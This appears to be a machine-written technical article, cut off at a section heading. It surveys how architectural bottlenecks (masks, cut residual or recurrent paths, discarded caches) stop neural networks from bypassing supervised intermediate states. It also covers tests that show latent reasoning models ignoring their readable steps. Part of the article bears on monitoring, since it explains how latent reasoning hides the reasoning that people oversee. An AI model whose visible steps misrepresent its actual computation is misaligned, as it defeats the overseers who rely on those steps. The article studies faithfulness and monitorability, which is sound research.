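# Architectural bottlenecks that stop neural networks from bypassing supervised intermediate states

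## Supervised hidden states and the routes around them

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of intermediate vectors, its hidden states. Sometimes the network's trainers know what the intermediate steps should be, because the training data include worked solutions or because a textbook algorithm solves the task. They can then train chosen hidden states, called *supervised states*, to match those steps. Supervised states appear in language models that reason in vectors instead of words, in networks that learn to execute algorithms such as sorting, and in image classifiers that predict human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, before predicting a label.

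A network can compute a supervised state correctly without using it, because other connections may carry information from the input to the answer. An *architectural bottleneck* removes those connections, so that everything the later steps receive has to pass through the supervised states. Designers create bottlenecks by cutting connections, masking attention, limiting how much a state can hold, or restricting a state to a finite set of values.

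### How information moves in a transformer

Much of the evidence comes from language models, and nearly all of those are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector for each token position. Every layer updates that vector by two additions, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in full and which come down to this:

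```
x_mid = x_old + attention(x_old at this and all earlier positions)
x_new = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)
```

Attention forms a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions, and the feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Each has a *residual connection*, which adds that part's input to its output, so information can skip the layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total of these additions as a communication channel in which information persists until some later layer deletes it. Any layer is therefore effectively connected to every later one.

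Ferrando and colleagues use a simplified model with two attention layers, in which the routes can be counted. Each layer adds its output to its input, so there are four paths from input to output: one through both layers, one through each layer alone, and one through neither. If the first layer computes the intended step, two of the four paths bypass that layer. With n such layers there are 2ⁿ paths, and half of them skip any given layer.

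In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, and *Sightline* (2026) bases its analysis of data flow on this fact. Hybrid models can also move information through their state-space layers. A standard transformer caches what attention needs from every earlier token, and this cache grows with the text, as Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*. Tokens in the answer can therefore still attend to the question, no matter how many reasoning steps come between them.

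### Training a state to match a step

To train a hidden state towards a known step, one needs something that translates between the two. The simplest choice is a *linear readout*, a single linear layer that predicts the intended step from the hidden state. Training then minimises a combined loss,

L = L_answer + λ L_step

where L_answer measures the error in the answer, L_step the error in the readouts, and λ the weight on the steps. Both terms are usually cross-entropies: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct token, which is zero only when that probability is 1.

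*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) uses exactly this form. Its method, LOTUS, is a form of *latent reasoning*, in which a language model carries out intermediate steps in hidden vectors instead of writing them out as text. LOTUS places a fixed number of blank positions between the question and the answer and runs the model over them several times. The step loss then trains the final vector at each position so that the model's own linear output layer predicts the matching token of a worked solution. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on grade-school math problems came within one point of a model that writes its steps out. But the readout plays no part in answering, because at test time the model generates the answer from the latent vectors and the cached question without ever decoding the latent steps.

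One reason to add a step loss is that training on the answer alone provides little signal for the latent vectors. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to use latent vectors between a math problem and its answer, supervising only the answer. The model did no better than a version without reasoning, and the training signal concentrated on the first vector. Another reason is to make the reasoning easier to inspect. People can monitor written reasoning for unwanted behaviour, but latent reasoning removes the text they would monitor, as Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) point out in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* A readout makes some monitoring possible again if the network really computes with what the readout displays.

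Methods differ in how tightly they tie each vector to a step. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, call supervision weak when training constrains the latent states only through the final answer or a final state, and strong when it aligns them with individual steps. Their examples include CODI for weak supervision and SIM-CoT for strong supervision.

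In CODI, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train a single model in two roles. As teacher, it writes out a worked solution and then the answer. As student, it produces six "continuous thoughts" after the question: at each step its last hidden state passes through a small network and becomes the next input vector. The loss is

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

with L_teacher for the written solution, L_student for the student's answer, and L_KD for the distance between the two roles at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". L_KD averages the absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden vectors at that colon over all layers, and only the student moves to reduce it. No individual thought has a target. Shen and colleagues did guard against one shortcut on the teacher's side. They left the last step of each worked solution out of the training text,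 because the model could otherwise copy that step's result straight to the colon, and the vector there would no longer reflect the reasoning. With GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of the test problems, against 44.1% with written reasoning and 19.1% with none.

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives each thought its own target. During training, a second language model receives only the k-th thought, z_k, and must generate the text of step k. The step loss is the sum of −log p(step k | z_k) over all steps, and its gradient flows back through this decoder into the thoughts. The decoder is removed after training. Wei, Liu and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy and stability. Coconut, an earlier method, supervises thoughts only through the text that follows them, and its accuracy fell to 12.5% when they raised the number of thoughts to five. Adding the decoder to Coconut in its standard setting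 with GPT-2 raised accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%. Because the decoder is a full language model, it may recover a step that a linear readout would miss, so a good reconstruction is weaker evidence than a successful linear readout that the vector represents the step explicitly.

Neither CODI nor SIM-CoT blocks the other routes to the answer. CODI's student and SIM-CoT both model the answer as P(answer | question, thoughts), so the answer position can attend directly to the question. Cui and colleagues found that some of these models still answer many problems with the latent steps switched off.

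### Two networks with the same losses

A small sum shows what the losses leave open. Take three digits a, b and c, and let "mod 10" mean that only the last digit counts. The intended computation is

s = a + b (mod 10)
answer = s × c (mod 10)

With a = 3, b = 4 and c = 2, the step is s = 7 and 7 × 2 = 14, so the answer is 4.

A *chained* network adds 3 and 4, holds 7 in its supervised state, and multiplies it by 2. A *parallel* network also holds 7 in its supervised state, where the readout detects it, but computes the answer directly from a, b and c. It might compute 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 2 = 8 and add them to get 14, which gives the answer 4, without using the stored 7.

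Both networks give the right readout and the right answer on all 1,000 possible inputs, so both have zero step loss and zero answer loss, and more training data of the same kind would not separate them. This is *underdetermination*, meaning that many different computations satisfy the same training losses. The step loss does not help because its gradient changes only the weights before the supervised state and those of the readout. Only the answer loss changes the weights after that state, and it has the same value whichever route carries the 4.

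An intervention does separate the two networks. If we overwrite the supervised state with 5 and leave a, b and c unchanged, the chained network computes 5 × 2 = 10 and outputs 0, while the parallel network still outputs 4. The replacement value must change the chained network's output. Overwriting 7 with 2 would not separate the networks, because 2 × 2 is also 4.

### Three gaps between the display and the computation

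The parallel network has a *bypass*, a path by which information reaches the answer without passing through the supervised state. Removing that path does not guarantee that the network performs the intended computation, because two other things can go wrong.

One is *leakage*, in which the supervised state carries information beyond the step it is meant to represent. Suppose a and b can reach the answer only through the state. The state is a vector with perhaps hundreds of entries, and representing one of ten digits takes only a few of them. The other entries can hold a and b themselves, with zero weight in the readout, and the later layers can compute the 4 from those. Whether an intervention detects this depends on how much of the vector it replaces. If an experimenter changes only the entries that the readout uses, from 7 to 5, the answer stays at 4, which exposes the leak. If the experimenter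 swaps in the whole vector from a run with a = 1 and b = 4, the hidden copies of a and b change too, and the answer becomes 0, just as it would in the chained network.

The other failure is unintended computation between states. The layers after a state can compute the wrong function even when the state holds only s and no path leads around it. Suppose the training data contained only c = 1 and c = 2. A network that computes s × 2^(c−1) then has zero loss, because 2^(c−1) equals c for both values. It also passes the overwriting test with 5. But for s = 7 and c = 3, it computes 7 × 4 = 28, which reduces to 8, while the intended rule gives 7 × 3 = 21, which reduces to 1. Bottlenecks restrict the paths into and out of a state and, if they are narrow, its contents, but they do not by themselves determine the function that connects one state to the next.

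### Bottlenecks as cuts in a graph

To find every bypass, it helps to draw the network as a graph, with a node for each input, state and output, and an arrow wherever one value enters directly into the computation of another:

```
Chained:    a, b --> s --> answer <-- c
Parallel:   a, b --> s          a, b, c --> answer
```

A bottleneck is a set of nodes whose removal leaves no path of arrows from the input to the answer. In the chained graph, deleting s cuts a and b off from the answer but not c, which has its own arrow, so the bottleneck for the whole input is {s, c}. In the parallel graph, every input still reaches the answer after s is deleted.

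The intended computation needs c after it has formed s, so the arrow from c is not a defect. Trained models have such arrows too. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on a task close to the example, where each value is the previous value times the next input, plus 1, modulo 50. With three inputs, the intermediate value formed in the continuous thoughts, while the last input went almost directly to the answer position, where the model combined the two. When Liang and Pan corrupted the last input and then restored the clean activations in the thoughts, accuracy did not recover at all. Restoring the clean activations at the answer position after the second layer brought accuracy back to 100%. The thoughts still mattered for the intermediate value, since blocking attention from the answer position to the thoughts and their start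 and end markers cut accuracy to 3.8%.

Attention that can read c from the question can generally read a and b as well. Blocking all access to the question also blocks c, unless the states carry c or a separate path carries only c.

In a transformer, the graph has one node for every layer at every position, so a single supervised vector blocks few of the paths from question to answer. Through attention, the answer position can read directly from the question tokens and from lower layers at the supervised position, which the model computes before the supervised vector. Whether a residual connection is a bypass depends on how the node is defined. If the supervised state is only what a layer adds to the running total, the rest of the total bypasses it. If the supervised state is the whole running total at that layer, the same information is inside the node, and the problem is leakage.

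The arrows show where the connections allow information to flow, whatever the trained weights are. A path whose weights are currently zero may carry the answer after further training. Removing the arrow rules out the bypass for every setting of the weights, which neither the step loss nor a successful overwriting test can guarantee.

### What the data-processing inequality limits

Information theory puts a number on what a cut achieves. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that one learns about X from seeing Y. Suppose that an output Y depends on an input X only through a state S, which one writes as the Markov chain X → S → Y. The *data-processing inequality* then states that

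I(X; S) ≥ I(X; Y).

No later processing can recover information about the input that the state has lost. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this to networks in which each layer takes its input only from the previous layer, a condition that a bypass breaks.

In the example, let a and b be independent random digits and fix c at 2. The pair (a, b) holds log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. The sum s holds log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and the answer, which takes only the five even values, holds log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The inequality can also be used to detect a bypass. If s is overwritten with 5 on every input, it holds zero bits about a and b. If s separates them from the answer, the answer must also hold zero bits about them, and in the chained network the answer is always 0. The parallel network's answer still varies with a and b,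 so some other path must exist.

The inequality limits the amount of information but does not determine what that information means. A state that held a − b (mod 10) would also carry 3.32 bits about the pair, but it would be useless for the task, because 3 and 4 give the same difference as 5 and 6, while the correct answers are 4 and 2. The step loss rules out that state, since no readout can get the sum from the difference. However, the loss still allows the state to hold a recoded sum, such as 3s (mod 10), which is 1 when s is 7. If each digit has its own unit, a linear readout can learn to translate this code and still output 7. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, stress that mutual information stays the same under any such invertible relabelling, and that for deterministic functions it does not distinguish a simple function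 from a very complicated one.

Counting the bits in a hidden state also does not show whether later layers can use them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which carry a lot of information about an opponent's plans but are useless until decrypted. Computation cannot add information, but it can make existing information more usable.

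The limit is also weaker when the state is larger. A digit needs only 3.32 bits, whereas Zhu and colleagues put the size of a typical hidden state at 40,960 bits (2,560 entries of 16 bits each).

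## Tests of whether models use the supervised states

We could tell the chained network from the parallel one by overwriting the stored 7 with a 5, because we had designed both and knew which vector stood for 5. Researchers rarely know how a trained model's states encode their contents, so they replace whole vectors, block attention to them, or decode an answer before the model has finished. These methods can give conflicting results on the same model, so interpreting them requires knowing what each one can establish.

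### Replacing a state

A replacement test runs the model twice on the same input. In the first run, the experimenter records the model's normal answer. In the second, the experimenter replaces the state with another vector, lets the model compute everything that follows, and compares the answers. If the answer stays the same when the substitute contains nothing relevant, the model did not need the original state to produce it. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the substitute may have disrupted the model in some other way.

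Replacing latent states with zeros is common but risky, because zero vectors may never have occurred in the model's training. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, tested an 8-billion-parameter language model that can switch from ordinary text to short blocks of latent steps. They selected math problems that the model had solved using such a block, so normal accuracy was 100% by construction. Zeroing the latent states cut accuracy to 33.3%, while random vectors of the same length cut it only to 90.5%. Skipping the block cut it to 81.0%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent step performs causally important computation. The random-vector result suggests otherwise, at least for most of these problems, because about nine in ten answers stayed correct even though the vectors held no information about the problem. Zeroing probably reduced accuracy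 largely because zeros were unusual inputs. The sample may also be small, since all three percentages would fit a set of 21 problems.

A state taken from another real run is a better substitute, because the model can process it normally and researchers can predict the new answer it should produce. Liang and Pan used this method on the modulo-50 arithmetic task described earlier. They paired prompts that had the same last input but different intermediate values, then moved the state from one prompt's run into the other's. The model gave the answer to the prompt the state came from in 90.1% of cases when they swapped the state at the marker that opens the latent steps, 80.1% at the first latent step, and 71.5% at the second. With 50 possible answers, accidental matches would be rare.

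The figure was 0.5% at the fifth step and zero at the sixth, yet linear readouts recovered the intermediate value with high accuracy at all six steps. A value can therefore be easy to read from a state even when changing that state has no effect on the answer.

Swap results can be misleading in two cases. If a state leaks information about earlier inputs, swapping the whole vector transfers that information along with the intended step. If several states hold copies of the same value, replacing one may change nothing even though the model uses the value.

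### Blocking attention to a state

Before attention forms its weighted sum, it computes a score for every position and turns the scores into weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero. Liang and Pan did this for the answer position in every layer and head. Blocking the latent steps together with their start and end markers gave the 3.8% accuracy mentioned earlier, measured on problems that the model normally solves. They then left one of these positions open at a time:

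| Only open position | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 97% |
| Latent step 3 | 94% |
| Latent step 4 | 80% |
| Latent step 5 | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 28% |
| End marker | 4% |

These results explain part of the swap experiment. The fifth step alone can support almost half of the answers, but replacing it had almost no effect while the earlier steps were available. Swapping the start marker's state changed nearly every answer, even though the marker supports almost none when it is the only open position. This is probably because the model computes the latent steps from the start marker, so swapping its state alters everything downstream, while blocking removes only what the answer position reads directly.

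A knockout shows that a path matters, but not what information it carries. Attention weights are even weaker evidence, because a position can receive a large weight without its contents affecting the answer. Cui and colleagues examined the weights in Coconut on one problem from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, and one from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They excluded the top token, which attracts attention whatever the input. For each piece of the ProsQA answer, the ten most attended remaining tokens all came from the question. For the GSM8K answer, most of the ten were latent steps. Two examples can't establish a general difference, but larger tests on the same two datasets suggest the same difference.

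### Early decoding and the insertion-sort baseline

The third method applies the model's final decoder to a state from the middle of the computation. If the decoder already outputs the answer, the model has reached it earlier than the intended procedure would.

*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) applies this method to the standard baseline of CLRS, a benchmark for networks that learn to execute textbook algorithms. CLRS supplies *hints*, recorded intermediate states of the algorithm, as training targets. Insertion sort builds a sorted list from left to right, moving each new number leftwards past larger ones until it fits. Its hints include the current order of the numbers and the positions that the algorithm is comparing. The baseline holds one vector for each number, and at every step each vector receives messages from all the others.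 Decoders predict the next hints from these vectors, but the vectors also pass to the next step, so information can bypass the hints.

Over 1,000 training updates, the error in the final output fell quickly while the error in the hints barely moved. The accuracy of a representative hint stayed low at every step. Mylonas and Spyropoulos then ran the output decoder early on 64 lists of 16 numbers. The decoded output was already sorted for 5 lists at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort finished none of these lists before step 14 and needed 15 steps for 59 of them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call the model's behaviour "rush-to-output".

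They caution that the decoder normally runs only at the end, so they were applying it where the model does not use it. An early sorted output is evidence against the states following insertion sort closely, especially alongside the poor hints, but it does not show that the model stops computing there or which sorting procedure it follows. A faster method is also possible because the connections allow every number to be compared with every other in one step, so a network could place each number by counting the smaller ones.

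Unlike the parallel network, which displayed the correct step but did not use it, the baseline never learned to display the steps. Longer training might have improved the hints, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model would then have used them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos later built a sorter that passes only discrete roles and the numbers themselves between steps.

It is also hard to interpret early decoding when it finds nothing. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a model's own output layer to 376 latent vectors from 47 questions about images. Every vector decoded to the same opening angle bracket, the first character of the marker that ends the latent steps. Yet a linear readout of the average latent vector identified a question's task type with 99.9% accuracy, so the vectors contained information that the output layer did not express.

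### Visual models that ignore their latent tokens

The clearest evidence of a bypass comes from models that answer questions about images. Some of these models generate a few latent tokens before the answer, as a kind of visual working space. During training, a loss pulls these tokens towards features of a helper image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the picture. The tokens are therefore supervised states, although their targets are image features rather than symbolic steps.

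Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four such models (LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn) by replacing the latent tokens with zeros, noise, or features from a crop of an unrelated image, or by removing them. On two visual perception benchmarks, for every model, at least one replacement kept accuracy within two percentage points of normal. One such replacement is enough to show that a model did not need its own tokens to reach that accuracy.

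Some replacements did lower scores, which shows why testing a single type is not enough. On a third dataset, one version of Monet scored 76% normally, 41% with its latent tokens replaced by zeros, and 78% with no latent tokens. Testing only zeros would have made the tokens seem essential.

Viveiros and colleagues tested whether the models had learned to use good latent tokens but could not generate them. They supplied tokens computed from the correct helper image, and accuracy hardly changed. For instance, LanteRn scored 78% with its own tokens and 79% with the supplied ones. A version of LanteRn given only meaningless placeholders in training also reached 79%. The crops repeated information already in the picture, so training did little to make the model read them from the latent tokens.

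To change that incentive, Viveiros and colleagues hid the relevant region of each training image and kept it in the helper image. Only the latent tokens now held the missing information. They retrained LanteRn on both versions of the data and measured accuracy with different latent tokens at test time:

| Latent tokens at test time | Original images | Masked images |
|---|---|---|
| From the correct helper image | 79% | 75% |
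| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |
| Placeholders in training and testing | 79% | 59% |

With masking, the wrong tokens lowered the score by 14 to 16 points. The same architecture and type of loss can therefore produce a model that uses its latent tokens if the data make them necessary. But the experimenters supplied the useful tokens, which the model could not have generated itself because its image lacked the region they described. In this set-up, the latent tokens work more like a second input than an intermediate step.

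A second experiment avoided that problem. Each puzzle showed a shape, a rotated copy of it and a third shape, and the model had to choose the picture in which the third shape had undergone the same rotation. The helper image demonstrated the rotation, which the model could in principle have worked out from the puzzle. LanteRn answered 86% of the puzzles correctly with tokens computed from this helper image, but only 25% to 30% with tokens that lacked the relevant information. Guessing would give 25%. With tokens it generated itself, it scored 33%, while a model trained with placeholders scored 34%. Its own tokens were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next. The model had therefore learned to use the intermediate step but not to compute it.

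Another way to test such tokens is to change the image. Xiao and colleagues edited pictures, for example by altering the colour of a mug, so that the correct answer changed in 81% to 86% of the image pairs, depending on the type of edit. LVR changed its answer in only 6% to 13%, and its latent tokens barely changed. The tokens therefore did not reflect the decisive detail. This is less direct evidence of a bypass, because most of the answers did not reflect it either. If the answers had changed with the edits while the tokens stayed the same, the information would have had to reach the answers by another path.

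### Latent steps in math and logic problems

In text-only models, the results depend strongly on the task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI with six latent steps, then ended those steps early by inserting the marker that closes them. For each problem, they found the smallest number of steps after which the answer no longer changed. On ProsQA and a similar logic dataset, the models rarely needed any latent steps. Models that write out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. On math problems, all the latent models needed at least some latent steps.

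Coconut's high score on ProsQA may come from its training rather than its latent reasoning. With GPT-2 it scored 98.0%, against 74.2% for written reasoning and 76.0% for a model trained only on answers. Its developers suggested that the latent steps search many paths in parallel. But the latent models had also trained on worked solutions, which the answer-only model never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer directly, with latent steps or with written steps, all from the same data. On ProsQA, direct answers came within 0.4 points of latent reasoning, so the models had apparently learned to solve the puzzles without the latent steps.

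The same comparison weakens the case for latent steps in math. In three of the four combinations of method and base model, direct answers scored less than one point below latent reasoning or slightly above it. In the fourth, CODI with GPT-2, the latent steps added 5.9 points. Early stopping may therefore exaggerate how much a model needs its latent steps, because a model trained always to take six steps has not been trained to answer without any.

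Cui and colleagues added random noise to the latent steps instead of removing them. The noise vectors were about a hundred times as long as the latent vectors. The following results are for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. CoLaR trains its latent vectors to match averages of groups of tokens from the written solution.

| Method | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, normal | ProsQA, noise |
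|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

For written reasoning, Cui and colleagues added noise to only the last token before the answer, and accuracy still collapsed even though the earlier steps remained available. Noise of this size evidently disrupts text generation as well as erasing information, so retained accuracy is more informative here than lost accuracy. This makes it more striking that three of the four latent methods kept nearly all their accuracy on ProsQA.

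Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar contrast when they zeroed one of six latent steps at a time. Several models changed 10% to 20% of their GSM8K answers, or more, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge the rate mostly stayed below 10%. The low rates do not prove that the latent steps are unused, since the other five remained and may have held the same information.

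Li and colleagues also measured how zeroing one step affected the later ones. They decoded an answer from each later step and measured how far the predicted probabilities had shifted. In written reasoning, the largest shift was usually at the next step. In latent reasoning, it was often further on, and in Coconut, zeroing an early step frequently affected the last step most. This suggests that a model may use its latent steps without using them as a chain.

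### Tasks and training set-ups that favour a bypass

A bypass is most likely when the model can get the answer without the intermediate step. For example, an image crop repeats part of the input, and a model can learn to solve ProsQA directly. Viveiros and colleagues' placeholder model is an easy way to check for this before training the full system. If a model with meaningless tokens scores as well as one with the correct intermediate states, the data provide no reason to use those states.

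More capable base models probably have more ways to reach an answer without the supervised states. In Cui and colleagues' noise test, CODI kept about half of its GSM8K accuracy with Llama, but only a fifth with the smaller GPT-2. Its accuracy with Llama under noise, 27.5%, is close to the 30.1% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured for a Llama model trained to answer directly. Li and colleagues found that stronger base models changed fewer answers after losing a step. A test on a small model may therefore underestimate how much a larger one bypasses the supervised states.

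In some tasks, the early steps matter little to the answer. In Liang and Pan's arithmetic, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 takes both 3 and 8 to 31 modulo 50. Any multiplier that shares a factor with 50 merges values in this way, and only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers do not. The chance that none of the last three multipliers merges values is (20/49)³, or about 7%, so the answer depends mainly on the last few inputs. With five or more inputs, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate values from the latent steps.

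With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier maps different values to the same result, so every input continues to matter. In this setting, the model's accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Removing an easy alternative does not ensure that the model learns to work through every step.

The form of supervision also matters, though the evidence is less clear. LVR and LanteRn receive correct latent tokens as input during the first stage of training but must generate their own at test time, which may be one reason those tokens are so poor. Xiao and colleagues instead supervised the model's own generated tokens. With this training, replacing the eight most attended tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer by 11 points, from 0.70 to 0.59, compared with 4 points for LVR. Reliance on the tokens had increased, but most of the probability remained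 after they were replaced.

In Cui and colleagues' noise test with Llama, the two strongly supervised methods, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, lost the largest share of their GSM8K accuracy. But with GPT-2, the weakly supervised Coconut lost 89% of its accuracy, more than CoLaR (85%) or SIM-CoT (83%). On ProsQA, CoLaR was the only latent method that fell close to chance (about 50%) with both base models, and no other latent method did so with either. However, the methods differ in many ways besides supervision, and CoLaR's GSM8K accuracy without noise was by far the lowest. Although SIM-CoT has a separate target for every latent step, it lost only 2.4 points on ProsQA with Llama because the answer position could still read the question.

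## Cutting residual, recurrent and attention paths

LanteRn used its latent tokens only because its masked training images left it no alternative. Removing a path from the architecture works regardless of the data and weights. But finding every path is hard, because a transformer has several kinds, and closing one often leaves the same information available through another.

### Paths past a supervised state

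In a model like SIM-CoT, each supervised state is the top-layer vector at a latent position, and the model feeds that vector back in as the next position's input. No attention layer reads the vector itself, because attention in each layer works on the output of the layer below. The feedback is therefore the only way the supervised state can affect the answer. Later positions get everything else from other vectors, along these paths:

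| Path | What it carries | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connection at the same position | A layer's input, added to its output | Supervising the whole running total, or removing the connection at that layer |
| Attention to earlier positions | The question, as represented in every layer | A mask in every layer and head |
| Cached states at the supervised position | Lower-layer vectors that the model computed on the way to the supervised state | Masking or discarding the cache |
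| Re-injected input | A fresh copy of the question at each step | Supplying only the part that the next step needs |

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) points out that a residual connection passes on both a block's input and its output. The connection therefore bypasses the supervised state only when that state is the block's output alone.

Cached states are an easily overlooked bypass. Suppose a model reads 3 and 4 and forms their sum, 7, in its top layer. Its lower layers may still hold 3 and 4 separately at the same position, and the answer position can attend to them there even when a mask hides the question.

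A strict bottleneck has to discard all of this. The next step starts with an empty cache and receives only the supervised vector and any other input the step is meant to use, such as the multiplier c in the earlier example. Residual connections in later layers can stay, because they carry only what came through the vector. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes in a proof that residual connections also create no links between positions. A cut between positions therefore has to block only attention, the cache and re-injected input. Designers need to remove a residual connection only when the cut runs between two layers at the same position.

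### Relays around a single mask

The simplest cut is a mask that stops the answer position from attending to the question. It can fail because the positions in between can still attend to the question and pass on what they store. Suppose the prompt is "3 4 2 =" and a mask hides the 3 and the 4 from the answer position. In layer 1, the "=" position attends to both digits and stores them. In layer 2, the answer position attends to "=" and retrieves them. The parallel network from the earlier example can still work this way.

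Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, using a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. When the question followed the image, they cut the answer position's attention to the question in all 36 layers, and accuracy fell from 58.8% to 53.2%. They explain the small drop by relays through the punctuation and the closing instruction to answer yes or no, which come after the question and which the answer position could still read. The numbers are weak evidence for relays, because guessing would give about 50%, so the cut removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

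Their measurements of the image tokens show more directly that intermediate positions take in information from earlier tokens. They gave the model one picture with two different questions and compared the vectors at the image positions. With the image first, the vectors were identical in every layer (cosine similarity 1.000), since those positions could not attend to the question. With the question first, similarity fell to 0.825 by the final layer. A later token that attends to these positions may then receive information about the question.

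Wang and colleagues applied a mask to written reasoning, where the same paths exist. While the model generates its answer, the answer tokens cannot attend to the question in any layer or head, but they can attend to the reasoning. Let H stand for the hidden states at the reasoning positions. Wang and colleagues prove that under this mask

p(answer | question, H) = p(answer | H).

Once H is fixed, the question has no further effect. But the model attends to the question while computing H, so H can contain parts of the question that are missing from the written reasoning. The mask therefore makes a bottleneck of the hidden states rather than of the text a person would read.

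One of Wang and colleagues' tests suggests that this matters in practice. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, they hid the entire question from the answer tokens of a fine-tuned Llama model. When they then replaced the question but kept the reasoning text fixed, 65% of the answers changed. They attribute the high rate to missing information, since the model can no longer see the statement it has to judge. Missing information would make the answers erratic, but two random draws from the same true-or-false distribution differ at most half the time. The new question probably still reached the answer through the hidden states of the reasoning tokens, which depend on the question even when their text stays the same. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test in which the answer options stayed visible, only 0.2% of the answers changed.

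Deleting the question and processing the reasoning text afresh removes this route. With the same fine-tuned model, deletion gave 93.8% accuracy on ARC-Easy and 85.6% on the harder ARC-Challenge, compared with 94.4% and 86.8% for the mask. Wang and colleagues prefer the mask, partly because it also did better on most of their faithfulness measures. Deletion still gives the stronger structural guarantee, because it keeps only the reasoning text.

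Even an incomplete mask can change a model's behaviour considerably. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the original Llama model changed 4.2% of its ARC-Easy answers. With the mask and no additional training, it changed 61.0%. The mask had little effect on accuracy with the real reasoning, which rose from 92.2% to 93.4% on ARC-Easy and fell from 86.2% to 84.4% on ARC-Challenge.

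Limiting attention to nearby positions does not prevent relaying either, since information can move further with each layer. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, trained six-layer models to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. When each position could attend only to itself, the validation loss was 2.49. Letting each position also attend to the one before it lowered the loss to 1.57, about the same as with unrestricted attention (1.58). The model probably needed more than the last two characters to predict this well, and six layers can relay information across six characters.

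To prevent relaying, a mask must hide the question from every position that could pass its content on, except the supervised ones. GeoLatent, described below, uses such a mask.

### Removing the recurrent path in ForgetNet

The insertion-sort baseline described earlier had a recurrent bypass because each step passed vectors to the next. Bohde, Liu and colleagues removed this path from the standard design for the same benchmark, CLRS, and called the result ForgetNet (*On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, 2024).

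At step t, an encoder turns the input and the current hints into vectors: x_i for each node i (a number in a list, for example), e_ij for each pair of nodes, and u for the graph as a whole. A graph neural network, which passes messages between the nodes, then computes new node vectors h_i. A linear decoder predicts the next hints from these or, at the last step, the output. The standard design also gives the network its own previous node vectors:

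```
Standard:    z_i(t) = [x_i(t), h_i(t-1)]
             {h_i(t)} = GNN({z_i(t)}, {e_ij(t)}, u(t))

ForgetNet:   {h_i(t)} = GNN({x_i(t)}, {e_ij(t)}, u(t))
```

The square brackets join two vectors into one. ForgetNet deletes the previous node vectors, so what the network has computed can reach the next step only through the hints.

The algorithms do not need the deleted term because they have the *Markov property*, meaning that the current state determines the next one, and CLRS records the whole state in its hints. In insertion sort, for example, the current order and the positions of the two pointers determine the next move.

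Bohde and colleagues trained both designs on all 30 CLRS algorithms with inputs of up to 16 nodes, and tested them mostly on inputs of 64 nodes. ForgetNet scored higher on 23 of the 30. Scores rose most on depth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, from 30% to 97%. On insertion sort, they rose from 71% to 95%. But scores fell from 53% to 38% on Floyd-Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, and from 80% to 62% on a simple string-matching algorithm.

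Removing the path helped less on depth-first search when Bohde and colleagues trained one network on all 30 algorithms together, raising the score only from 36% to 39%. ForgetNet still did better than the network with the path on 20 of the 30 algorithms.

### Optimization failure and the gate in G-ForgetNet

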